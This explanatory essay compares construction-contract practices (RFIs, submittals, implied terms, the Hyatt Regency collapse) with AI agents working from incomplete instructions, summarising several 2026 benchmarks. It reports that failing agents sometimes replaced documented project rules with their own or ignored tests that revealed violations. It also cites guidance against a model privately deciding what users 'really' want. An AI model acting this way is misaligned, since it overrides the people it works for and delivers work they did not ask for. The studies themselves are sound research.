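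Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what someone wants. OpenAI has thus let in more evidence from outside the documents, whereas A201 makes the signed contract supersede earlier negotiations. A construction firm can do without that evidence because the contract is hundreds of pages long, but an agent given a one-sentence instruction has little else to show what the person wants.

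Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarizes the change as asking the model to grasp what people want instead of following instructions word for word. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that also warns against the opposite extreme, which this summary omits. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. If the model expects that a user would regret sending an angry email, it can raise the point, but it may not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

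Contractors reading A201 are in much the same position. They may infer a hinge, but they may not enlarge the children's room because they think the town would prefer it. Mowshowitz considers the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so the 2025 rules remain a fair guide to how it works. He regrets one change, which moved the control of side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

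*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, deals with unstated standards more directly. It asks Claude to interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect "background desiderata", the standards that people expect without mentioning them. For example, someone who asks for a change to a program probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language. Claude should also consider the purpose behind a request, so if it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them. Similarly, a contractor has a duty to report errors in the drawings but not to correct them.

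### TiGanEval: requirements that only the project reveals

These documents describe what the companies want models to do. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark, TiGanEval, to test whether models can do it. The benchmark contains 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks. In each task, the user's instruction leaves out most of what the project requires, but the agent can learn the rest from the code, records of past runs or experiments.

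In the main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge customers twice.

Every task has five requirements, which a program can check. The first instruction covers none of them in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. Another model plays the user, who doesn't know the other requirements and, when asked about them, answers "I do not know" and sends the agent back to the project. If the submitted work fails, the user reports a visible consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent may try again, up to four times in all. AI agents built the tasks by removing information from fully specified ones, and human experts reviewed each task to check that the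 evidence was sufficient and that no file gave the answer away.

Liu and colleagues tested each model in three versions. In the "full" version, the instruction stated every requirement. In the "partial" version, the model received the incomplete instruction and a prompt to treat the user's messages as evidence about the project. In the "literal" version, the prompt told the model to treat the instruction as the complete specification and infer nothing more. The table shows results for four of the eight frontier models, giving the percentage of tasks in which each met all five requirements.

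| Model | Full, first attempt | Partial, first attempt | Partial, within four attempts | Literal, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 3.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 3.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 10.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 9.4 |

Across the eight, the success rate on the first attempt fell by 53 to 67 points when the instruction was incomplete. The way the benchmark defines success makes this fall look especially steep. If each requirement counts as 1 when the agent meets it and 0 when it doesn't, success is the product of all five:

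U = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅

An agent that met each of a task's five requirements independently 95% of the time would succeed on 77% of tasks (0.95⁵). At 80%, it would succeed on 33%. The average share of requirements met, which Liu and colleagues call the score, still fell by a large amount, 23 to 43 points.

Telling a model to treat instructions as evidence raised its first-attempt score by 16 to 34 points over the literal prompt. But the literal prompt forbade agents to infer requirements from the project's records, so the gain comes from comparing two opposite instructions. A programmer who adds the evidence instruction to an ordinary prompt should expect a smaller gain.

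Liu and colleagues had three of the models investigate the project and write a plan before editing anything, and none succeeded more often. The scores of Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell by more than 11 points each, while GPT-5.6-Luna's rose by about 4. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then faithfully carried out an incomplete plan. The experiment tested one simple form of planning, but the result fits what happens in construction, where a detailed schedule of work doesn't help a contractor who has misread the drawings.

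Complaints from the user helped more, but their effect was limited. The frontier models met 37% to 59% of the reported requirements at the next attempt, but at most 18% of the remaining ones before the user reported them. The user reports a symptom, and the agent has to work out the rule behind it. In one task, the user reported that a program had finished reading data without releasing its network connection. The rule also covered cases where reading failed or the program abandoned it halfway, so an agent that repaired only the reported case still failed.

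Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts and attributed 72 of them to mishandled evidence. In 25, the agent replaced a documented project rule with one of its own. In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the violation but never acted on it. In another 10, it implemented the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it.

The benchmark consists of tasks with large gaps, so it can't show how common such gaps are. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 real coding sessions and found that in 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Human annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements before the user stated them. But they counted evidence from the whole session up to that point, including errors that appeared only after work had begun. So the figure doesn't mean that a careful agent could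 have found half of the missing requirements at the start and would have needed to ask about the rest.

The benchmark also requires more research from an agent than building law requires from a bidder. Spearin did not have to research the history of the neighborhood's drains, but the agent is expected to read old payment logs before adding a module. The higher standard is reasonable because an agent can search a year of logs in minutes.

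### Project records and trade custom as sources of implied terms

An agent can fill a gap from the project's own records or from general programming practice. Suppose the programmer's request for a reservations page doesn't say what happens when a resident cancels. The records might show that the library's events page keeps canceled registrations and marks them, because the staff count them every month. The agent should then do the same with canceled reservations, even if general practice is to delete the row.

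American contract law ranks the two sources the same way. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of that law, gives the most weight to the express terms, then to the parties' conduct under the contract and their previous dealings, and then to trade usage. The parties' own conduct is usually better evidence of what they want than the practice of others in their trade.

Custom is easier for an AI agent to use than the records, because the model learned it in training but has to find and read the records each time. This can lead an agent to rely on custom too soon, and the agents that replaced a documented rule with their own may have done something like this. A contractor that relies on custom also has to prove it, as Metric did, while a model's impression of normal practice may be out of date or come from another kind of project.

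Records are weaker evidence when they show only what happened. A log full of double charges doesn't mean the shop wants to charge people twice. In TiGanEval's research tasks, the missing requirements were about things like experimental controls and budgets, and breaking them produced no error message. The frontier models achieved 30% to 66% of their full-information scores on these tasks, compared with 56% to 81% on the software tasks.

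When the records and custom conflict, the conflict may itself be a patent ambiguity. If the library's existing pages store residents' card numbers without encryption, the agent shouldn't do the same on the new page merely because it is the local precedent. It should protect the card numbers on the new page and tell the programmer about the existing ones.

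## Requests for information: asking before building

A contractor has much the same duty to report problems as the agent that finds unencrypted card numbers. Under section 3.2.2 of A201, before starting each part of the work, the contractor must study and compare the documents for that part, take measurements and look at the site conditions that affect it. If the contractor finds an error, inconsistency or omission, it must promptly report the problem to the architect as a request for information (RFI).

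Under the clause, the contractor studies the documents to coordinate its own work, not to find errors. The contractor therefore has to report only the errors it discovers or is told about, a lighter duty than the Texas law on defective designs imposes. Section 3.2.3 applies the same rule to violations of the building code.

Section 3.2.4 sets the contractor's liability for errors in the drawings. Suppose the library's mechanical drawings run an air duct through a steel beam. If the superintendent notices the clash but doesn't report it, and the town later pays $9,000 to reroute the finished duct, the contractor owes the town whatever a prompt report would have saved. If the superintendent reports the clash, the contractor isn't liable for the architect's mistake. A contractor that never compared the mechanical and structural drawings may also have to pay, since comparing them is part of its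 duty. But it could argue that a comparison made only to coordinate the work would not have revealed the problem.

A bidder has to ask some questions before signing the contract. If a bidder loses a claim by staying silent about a patent ambiguity, an RFI sent six months after signing won't restore it.

### From a question on site to an entry in the log

In this invented example, the library's contractor signed the contract without asking about door 14, which is missing from the door schedule. The door supplier now asks which lock to order. The contractor first checks the documents for the answer, then sends the architect an RFI.

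| Part of the RFI | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | RFI 37, March 2 | Lets everyone refer to the same question |
| Reference | Floor plan, sheet A-101; door schedule, sheet A-601 | Shows the architect where the problem is |
| Question | The plan shows door 14 but the schedule omits it. Which lock does it need? | States one decision for the architect to make |
| Proposed answer | An ordinary lock, as on two other outside doors | Lets the architect simply agree |
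| Reply needed by | March 16, because the carpenters close the wall on March 23 | Explains the urgency |
| Cost and time | No change with an ordinary lock; an electronic lock would add $2,500 | Warns of a possible claim |

*Lean Principles for the Management of Construction Submittals and RFIs* (Alves, Pestana and colleagues, 2016) says an RFI should contain a reference to the drawing or specification paragraph, the information needed, and the effect on the schedule. A proposed answer is usually optional. It can save the architect time, and the contractor often knows which products the supplier can deliver soonest.

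The architect answers the question or passes it to the consultant who designed that part of the building. For door 14, the electrical engineer may have to confirm that there is power nearby. A201 requires a written reply within the time the parties have agreed on, or otherwise with reasonable promptness. A contractor therefore can't impose a deadline on the architect by writing a date on the form.

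When the reply arrives, the contractor sends it to the door supplier and the electrician and logs it with the dates and the name of whoever answered. Tadt, Hanna and Whited (2012), in *Best Practices from WisDOT Mega and ARRA Projects*, a report for Wisconsin's transportation department, point out that a well-classified log reveals patterns in why and when people ask. If ten RFIs concern the door schedule, for example, the architect should correct the whole schedule before more arrive. The log also helps contractors prove that a change occurred. Alves and colleagues mention anecdotal reports from specialty contractors that questions on some projects now circulate informally, which leaves them unable to prove or price a change later.

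Suppose the architect replies that door 14 needs an electronic lock. The reply gives the architect's interpretation of the documents, but it can't raise the price or extend the schedule, because the architect generally has no authority to spend the town's money. The AIA's standard RFI form includes a note to this effect. If the contractor considers the lock extra work, section 3.2.4 requires it to submit a claim, and A201 normally gives it 21 days to begin one. If a reply could change the price, two lines answering a routine question could cost the town $2,500 before anyone there knew about it.

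### How many RFIs there are, and how long the answers take

The best-known figures come from *Impact & Control of RFIs on Construction Projects*, a 2013 report by the Navigant Construction Forum, part of a consulting firm. The report covers 1,362 projects and about 1.08 million RFIs, an average of 796 per project, or 9.9 for every $1 million of construction. The median reply took 9.7 days, and more than a fifth of the RFIs never received a reply. Some of those questions may have been withdrawn or settled by telephone, so the share left unresolved is probably smaller.

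Navigant also estimated that reviewing and answering an RFI takes about eight hours and costs $1,080. In a newsletter for concrete contractors, Suprenant (2020) multiplies these figures by roughly 800 RFIs and gets more than 6,000 hours and about $860,000 for a typical project.

Navigant included only projects with at least 100 RFIs, and 79% of those projects were in Australia and New Zealand, so these figures don't describe an ordinary building. At 9.9 RFIs per $1 million, a $6 million library would produce about 59, too few to be included. The $1,080 figure is even less reliable because it comes from an informal survey, not records of the time people spent.

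*Request for information frequency and their turnaround time in construction projects* (Aibinu, Carter and colleagues, 2019) later used data from the same online platform, Aconex, to examine 53,042 RFI records from 168 projects in Australia and New Zealand, an average of about 316 per project. Larger and more complex projects had more RFIs per day and slower replies. Replies were also slower where each firm had fewer people using the platform, which suggests understaffing is part of the problem. On complex projects the questions tended to come later, when there is usually more finished work to undo.

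Faster software may not help much, since Alves and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which web-based systems did not speed up replies. Better drawings might help more. In *Quantifying the Time and Cost Associated with the Request for Information (RFI)*, a student dissertation based on Australian engineering firms' projects, Sparksman (2015) found that insufficient information was one of the main causes of RFIs.

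### RFIs as ammunition

A contractor can write a question in ten minutes, while the architect may need hours to answer it. A late reply may give the contractor grounds to claim for delay. Some contractors therefore send questions that are already answered in the documents, or use the request form to record complaints. They later present the long log of requests as proof that the design was bad.

Navigant describes a claim built on 4,000 RFIs, of which only about 350 were real questions. In *Caddell Construction Co. v. United States* (2007), the Court of Federal Claims did not accept that a large number of RFIs alone shows that the government's design was defective. A large project produces many questions even when the design is sound, and some come from the contractor's misreading. The contractor still has to identify the errors in the drawings and show what they cost.

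On well-run projects, most questions seem to be justified. Hanna, Tadt and Whited (2012), in *Request for Information*, studied major highway projects in the Midwest and, by Navigant's account, judged 13.2% of the RFIs unjustified. They chose only projects that finished on time, within budget and without claims, so the proportion is likely to be higher on projects that end in court.

Some contracts discourage needless questions by charging for them. Under the AIA's standard owner-architect agreement, the architect can bill the owner extra for answering an RFI if the contractor could have found the answer in the documents, and some owners pass that charge on to the contractor. A subcontractor may then hesitate to ask about a real danger. Contractors also complain about the replies. SMACNA's *Making RFIs More Effective*, a paper from an association of sheet metal and air conditioning contractors,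 argues that nobody can reasonably expect contractors to meet schedules and budgets without critical information.

### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the chance that an assumption is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking and waiting for the answer. Going ahead on the assumption costs p × L on average, so asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

If c is Navigant's $1,080 and the contractor is 90% sure of its assumption (p = 0.1), L has to exceed $10,800 for an RFI to be worth sending. At that confidence, the contractor shouldn't ask about a paint color if repainting the wall would cost $600, but it should ask where to set the bolts in a foundation if moving them later would cost $30,000.

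The $1,080 doesn't include the cost of waiting. Suppose a crew that costs $2,400 a day sits idle for seven working days until the reply arrives. That adds $16,800, so c rises to $17,880 and L must exceed $178,800. If the contractor had asked three weeks earlier, while the crew had other work, the threshold would have stayed near $10,800. If one RFI in five gets no answer, asking prevents the loss only 80% of the time, which raises the threshold from $10,800 to $13,500 even when the crew is never idle.

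The rule identifies the best choice for the project as a whole, but each party considers only its own share of the costs. The architect bears much of c, and the contractor may be able to pass L to the owner under *Spearin*, so neither has quite the right incentive. The rule is also meant for cases where the contractor is unsure about something in the documents. Once the contractor has discovered an error, A201 requires a report regardless of the rule's result.

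For the agent building the reservations page, time is a more convenient unit than money. Suppose each question takes five minutes of the programmer's time. This figure and the others are invented.

| Assumption | p | L (minutes) | p × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heading should be dark blue | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Go ahead |
| A reservation can last two hours | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | Go ahead and mention it |
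| Residents don't have to log in | 0.3 | 60 | 18 | Ask |
| Nobody needs last year's registrations, so the agent can delete them | 0.02 | 2,400 | 48 | Ask |

Only the deletion is worth a question, even though the agent is almost certainly right about the old registrations and probably wrong about the two-hour limit. When the agent goes ahead without asking, it should list its assumptions in its final message, because the programmer can correct a known assumption sooner and with less work. Before asking, the agent should look for the answer itself. Reading the project's files may bring p close to zero, and the simulated user in TiGanEval didn't know the answers.

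p and L are hard to estimate. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trained an agent to follow a similar rule without anyone supplying these numbers. During training, they took a conversation with a simulated user and continued it in two ways. In one version the agent asked a particular question, and in the other it carried on as it normally would. The value of the question is the difference between the two versions' average scores, after subtracting any penalty the test assigned to interactions. They trained a small predictor to estimate this value, and the finished agent asks the question only if the estimate is positive, which corresponds to p × L − c > 0.

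This method distinguishes useful questions from merely informative ones. If a traveler has to choose between two flights on the same airline, asking when they have to arrive can affect the choice, but asking which airline they prefer can't.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with more than a dozen alternatives in ten test settings, using a small model, Qwen3-4B. Their method had the highest average in all ten. On a travel test it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the best alternative, and in judging whether an instruction was incomplete it scored 84.0%, against 77.5%. Two of its other leads were smaller than one point, which is less than the variation between training runs. All the users were simulated, and the agent's predictor could choose what to ask about only from a prepared list, so it never had to come up with a question nobody had anticipated.

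### Agents that don't notice the gap

An agent that doesn't realize it is making an assumption has in effect set p to zero. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found this problem in deep research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations.

They began with two weeks of conversation logs from three junior researchers. In 176 cases, the researcher's final query contained information missing from the first. The first query often left out the scope, such as the period or country (45%), a precise technical term (37%), or a preference about the answer (33%). A model then created synthetic incomplete queries by removing the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, and two of the researchers running the study checked the results.

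Three agents answered both the complete and the incomplete questions, and another model scored each report against the complete question. Removing even one important detail significantly reduced how well the reports met the user's needs. The agents often didn't notice that something was missing, and when they did, they often continued without asking. Their searches relied less on the user's words and more on what they had learned in training.

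For the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the cited sources supported the claims about as often as before. A user could therefore check every reference in such a report, find them all correct, and still have a report on the wrong country.

### What agents gain by asking first

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answers help. They based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request for new software and can question a simulated client, a model that has the full requirements. Another model reviews each reply before the agent sees it. In the standard version, the agent then builds the software without further contact, and it passes only if the software passes every acceptance test.

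Two of the nine models also went through other versions. The table gives the percentage of tasks each one passed.

| Model | No questions | Questions during coding | All questions before coding | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 26 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 13 | 39 | 71 |

Asking before coding closed more than half of the gap between no information and full information. Part of this gain comes from the tests, which require the software to start in a certain way and use certain formats. An agent that can't ask about these requirements may fail even if its program is otherwise good. The gain would probably be smaller for an agent adding a page to an existing website, because it could read such details in the code. SWE-Clar doesn't show whether agents would ask without prompting, because the instructions told them to ask.

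The best of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 67% of the tasks in the standard version. The agents tended to stop asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, they had complete information on only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

Surprisingly, the models did much worse when they could keep asking questions during the work, as a contractor does. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused assumptions they had since abandoned with the current requirements. The agents also understood the requirements less well at the end, perhaps because they put off important questions and then never asked them. Both models were among the lower scorers, so stronger models might do better. For now, the result supports something like A201's approach, in which the contractor studies the documents for each part of the work before starting that part.

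The reviewing model sent back 561 of the client's 4,418 draft replies, and slightly over half of the 561 contained an error. A real client has no such reviewer, so agents that rely on real clients' answers may do worse than these scores suggest.

### How many questions to ask, and which ones

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied whether asking more questions produces better results. They took 500 reports of software problems and had GPT-5 remove some information from each. One model then wrote a single set of questions, GPT-5, simulating a user who had the full report, answered them, and a separate coding agent tried to fix the problem.

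As models asked more questions, success leveled off and the user could answer a smaller share of them. This doesn't prove that extra questions do harm, because a model may ask more about problems that are harder to fix. But many of the extra questions were useless because the user couldn't answer them. A user can share an error message, for example, but probably doesn't know the order in which the program's internal components run.

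Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that users could answer and that were likely to affect the result. They tested it on 250 of the reports.

| Who wrote the questions | Average number of questions | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the coding agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

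CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three problems out of 250, so the two are best treated as equal on fixes. CLARITI's advantage is that it needed about 40% fewer questions. A version trained without the reward for answerable questions fixed only 24.4% of the problems, barely more than the agent fixed without asking any.

Questions also take less of the user's time when asked together. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven coding agents on 2,250 ambiguous versions of 750 programming problems. The simulated user followed a fixed script, so every agent that asked about the same thing got the same answer. GPT5-Coder, which tended to put several questions in one message, recovered 95% of the missing technical details, each after an average of 1.5 turns of conversation. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and needed 2.4 turns, often because it generated its next question only after receiving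 the previous answer.

The count of turns can mislead because it leaves out details the agent never obtained. CodeLlama-70B took only 1.6 turns per detail but recovered 39% of the details. The models are also fairly old, and most of the problems are short exercises. A programmer who has to make twelve decisions about a real website might prefer two or three messages to one very long one.

### Which parts of the RFI form have been tried on agents

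SWE-Clar comes closest to testing the RFI form. Its agents were prompted to base their questions on what they had observed, prefer one decision per message, and propose reasonable options where useful. But they all received the same prompt, so the results don't show how much a reference or a proposed answer contributes. Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewarded questions specific to the problem, but did not report a version without that reward.

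When an agent proposes an answer to its own question, a busy programmer may approve whatever it suggests. A fair test would give one group of people only the question and another group the question with a proposed answer, then compare how long they took and how often they chose what they actually wanted. Simulated users are poorly suited to this test because they don't get tired or busy.

None of these experiments tested deadlines either. A simulated user replies at once, which removes the wait that often makes an RFI expensive. If a real programmer has gone home for the night, an agent could state when it needs the answer and what it will do in the meantime, such as building the part of the page that is the same whether or not residents log in. If the choice is easy to reverse, the agent could also proceed with its proposed answer after the deadline, but it should not treat silence as permission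 to delete the old registrations.

The agents in SWE-Clar kept the whole conversation, which differs from a log because outdated answers stay in the text beside their replacements. A simple log could be a file that lists each question, its current answer, and any earlier answers that were replaced. If Li and colleagues are right that agents confuse old assumptions with current requirements, such a file should help most when an agent asks questions while coding.

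## Submittals: showing the proposed work before it is built

A contractor sends an RFI only when it knows it has a question. A submittal can reveal a misunderstanding that nobody has noticed, because it shows the architect what the contractor intends to install. At that point, a correction is still cheap. The AIA's A201 defines the first three kinds in this table, and the specifications for a particular building usually describe the fourth.

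| Submittal | What the contractor provides | Example from the library |
|---|---|---|
| Shop drawing | A drawing, diagram or schedule made specially for the job, often by a subcontractor or supplier | The woodwork shop's drawings of the checkout desk |
| Product data | A manufacturer's standard sheets, charts and instructions | The catalog page for the desk's drawer locks |
| Sample | A physical example that sets a standard for judging the work | A piece of stained oak |
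| Mock-up | A full-size trial section of an assembly | Six feet of brick wall with a window in it |

A mock-up can expose problems that don't appear in drawings of the separate parts. For example, the mason may find that nobody can reach behind the window frame to seal it. Laboratories test some mock-ups by spraying them with water under air pressure to imitate a storm. Mock-ups are expensive, so architects generally reserve them for assemblies that repeat across a building or would be hard to repair.

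Soon after the award, the contractor must send the architect a submittal schedule for approval. Suppose the checkout desk has to arrive on September 1 and takes eight weeks to make. The woodwork shop then needs approved drawings by July 7. If the architect reviews the drawings twice, taking two weeks each time, and the shop needs a week in between for corrections, the first drawings are due on June 2. A contractor that doesn't submit a schedule, or doesn't keep to it, can't claim extra time or money for the time the architect's reviews take.

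### One shop drawing, from the woodwork shop to the architect

The contract drawings show a desk with a plywood core, an oak surface and a lowered section for people in wheelchairs. The desk fills an alcove about 12 feet wide. The woodwork shop draws every panel, joint and drawer, and sends its drawings to the contractor.

Under A201, the contractor must review and approve the drawings before sending them to the architect. By sending them, the contractor represents that it has verified the materials and site measurements, or will do so, and that it has coordinated the drawings with the rest of the work. Here the superintendent measures the alcove and finds it is 11 feet 10 inches wide. The electrical drawings show an outlet behind one of the drawers. The shop corrects both problems, and the contractor stamps the drawings and forwards them.

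The architect then returns them with a stamp of its own. The wording varies between firms, but there are usually four possible responses:

- "Approved" or "no exceptions taken" means that the shop can start.
- "Approved as noted" means that it can start if it makes the corrections marked on the drawings.
- "Revise and resubmit" means that the architect needs to see a corrected version first.
- "Rejected" means that the proposal doesn't meet the contract.

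Under A201, the contractor may not do that part of the work before approval. If the architect asks for a wider lowered section and the shop also changes the hinges, the contractor must point out the new hinges when it resubmits. Otherwise the second approval doesn't cover them.

### What approval leaves unchanged

Shop drawings show how the contractor proposes to meet the contract. Approval doesn't make them contract documents, so the desk still has to match the original drawings and specifications. As with delegated design, the architect checks them only against the information given and the design concept. The contractor remains responsible for dimensions and quantities, and approval of one item doesn't extend to the assembly that contains it.

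Suppose a note on the shop's sixth sheet specifies a particleboard core, which is cheaper than plywood and swells when wet. The architect overlooks the note and approves the drawings. Under section 3.12.8, the contractor still owes the town a plywood desk. To be excused, the contractor would have needed to point out the substitution specifically when it sent the drawings. It would also have needed either the architect's written approval of the substitution as a minor change, or a change order or construction change directive authorizing it. A minor change can't alter the price, so if the town wanted a $600 credit for the cheaper core, it would need a change order.

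The contractor and the shop are in the best position to know what they changed, while the architect would have to search for it. If a stamp excused every departure in the drawings, a contractor could profit by listing cheaper materials in the small print. Contractors may still think it unfair that they have to wait for an approval they can't rely on. The architect also has less reason to look closely, since the contractor remains responsible for most of the errors the architect misses.

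### "Or equal" products and substitutions

An architect who names a product may add "or equal", which lets the contractor offer another product of the same quality. A long-standing federal clause, FAR 52.236-5, treats a brand name as a standard of quality even without those words. The contractor may use any product that the government's contracting officer judges equal, unless the contract specifies otherwise. Public owners like such wording because it prevents one manufacturer from dictating the price.

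The difficulty is deciding in which respects the product must be equal. A competitor's roof membrane might match the named one in thickness and strength but carry a 10-year warranty instead of a 20-year one. The specifications should therefore list the characteristics that matter. The contractor normally has to submit product data, samples or test results to prove that its product has them.

If the contract allows only the named product, offering a different one is a request to change the contract. Except for minor changes that the architect can approve, section 3.4.2 of A201 requires a substitution to have the architect's evaluation, the owner's consent, and a change order or construction change directive. A typical request form asks for the reason, a side-by-side comparison, and the effects on price, schedule, and other parts of the building. For example, a different rooftop air conditioner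 may cost less and cool just as well, but weigh so much more that the roof needs stronger beams.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) attributed the collapse to weak joints between the fourth-floor walkway and the rods that held it up.

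The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway to those of the second-floor walkway. A nut and washer under each beam supported it. The fabricator, Havens Steel, had difficulty making this arrangement and proposed two sets of rods. One set would hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof, and the other the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor beams.

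The upper rods carried both walkways in either design. The joints at the fourth-floor beams held up only the fourth-floor walkway when the rods were continuous, but had to hold up both walkways when the rods were separate. Similarly, if two people hang from a rope, each depends on his or her own grip. If the lower person lets go of the rope and holds the upper person's ankles, the upper person's grip has to support them both.

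The load on each joint follows from the weight of one span, the stretch of walkway between supports. According to the drawings, a typical span weighed about 16,500 pounds. At the design load of 100 pounds per square foot, it also had to carry 24,100 pounds of people:

16,500 + 24,100 = 40,600 pounds

Each beam carried half of the span on either side of it, or one whole span in total, and had a joint at each end. Each joint in the original design therefore had to carry half of 40,600 pounds, or 20,300 pounds. With separate rods, the fourth-floor joint also carried the second-floor walkway's share, which brought the maximum to 40,700 pounds.

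A joint designed to the building code should be stronger than this, because the code includes a safety margin. The National Bureau of Standards multiplied the loads by 1.67 to find the minimum strength it would expect, then tested copies of the joints to estimate the strength of the originals.

| | Continuous rods, as designed | Separate rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load on a fourth-floor joint | 20,300 lb | 40,700 lb |
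| Strength expected under the code | 33,900 lb | 68,000 lb |
| Strength estimated from tests | 20,500 lb | 18,600 lb |
| Estimated strength as a share of expected strength | 60% | 27% |

The most heavily loaded joint probably carried no more than 21,400 pounds that evening, of which people accounted for only about 2,500. The walkways had barely been able to support their own weight since they were built. With the continuous rods of the original design, no joint between the rods and these two walkways would have carried more than about 11,500 pounds, so that design would have held that evening even though it was far below what the code required.

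The court's opinion gives the strength of the finished joints as 31% of the code requirement. In the National Bureau of Standards report, however, the load at the time of the collapse was 31% of the strength the joints should have had.

### How the drawings passed review

Daniel Duncan was in charge of structural engineering at G.C.E. International, and Jack Gillum, its president, put his seal on the structural drawings. Duncan testified that he intended Havens to design the joints. But his drawings made the joints look finished and left out loads Havens would have needed, so Havens assumed G.C.E. had designed them.

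When Havens proposed the separate rods, Duncan approved the change without doing the necessary calculations. The Missouri Court of Appeals found that he also assured one of the architects that the change was structurally sound, although the engineers said the architect had asked only about its appearance.

Havens then prepared the shop drawings. A technician at G.C.E. checked the sizes and materials, and asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one to two. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of joints like these, but Duncan never worked out what the assembled joint would look like. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the drawings.

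The engineers had another chance to find the error after the atrium roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection personally. G.C.E. checked only the roof steel, but reported that it had also checked the walkways and found them satisfactory.

The structural engineer was responsible for calculating the joint's strength and hadn't done it, though three stamps made it look as though three firms had accepted the joint. A fourth stamp from somebody else would hardly have helped. A rule like section 3.12.8 wouldn't have been enough either, because Havens pointed out the change and Duncan specifically approved it. Under such a rule, the reviewer has to decide whether to approve a change but can still do so without doing the arithmetic. If the request had stated that the change would double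 the load on the fourth-floor joints, Duncan would have found it much harder to call the two designs basically the same.

### The engineers' defense and the court's answer

Missouri's licensing board revoked the licenses of Duncan, Gillum and G.C.E. The three argued that engineers customarily relied on fabricators to design some connections. Gillum testified that he had no authority over the fabricator's employees and so couldn't accept responsibility for their drawings.

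The Missouri Court of Appeals answered that state law made an engineer who sealed any of the plans responsible for the whole engineering project, unless he disclaimed particular documents in writing. Gillum hadn't done so, and a custom can't override a statute. The same law exempted fabricators' employees from licensing, and the court found it inconceivable that the legislature had meant to excuse licensed engineers from responsibility for engineering decisions made by unlicensed people. It upheld the revocations but reversed one finding against Gillum, about the atrium check, because the board hadn't included it in the charges.

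The custom existed, and the steel industry's code now permits a version of it. But even under that custom, an engineer had to tell the fabricator that the fabricator was designing the joint. Asking for sealed calculations would also have shown whether anyone had done the work. The court observed that the mistakes in the original drawings might not have been critical if the shop drawings had been meaningfully reviewed.

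### Plans, previews and dry runs

AI agents have several counterparts to submittals. The agent working on the library's reservations page can write a plan, much like a shop drawing, for the programmer to approve. As a mock-up, it can build a preview, which is a working copy of the page that residents can't see. For a risky command, it can do a dry run, which lists what the command would change without changing anything. Many products also show permission prompts, where the user can approve a single action just before the agent takes it.

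Writing a plan did not reliably improve the agents' own work in TiGanEval, so much of a plan's value depends on whether a person catches its mistakes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. An agent drafted a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation, and the study varied how much people took part in each stage.

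Involving people helped repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, but on some tasks it made the plans worse. It also took a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. They didn't learn when to trust the agent, possibly because its wrong plans looked plausible. The agents in this study are now old. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make may be harder to spot.

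### What happened to permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company identifies a problem it calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

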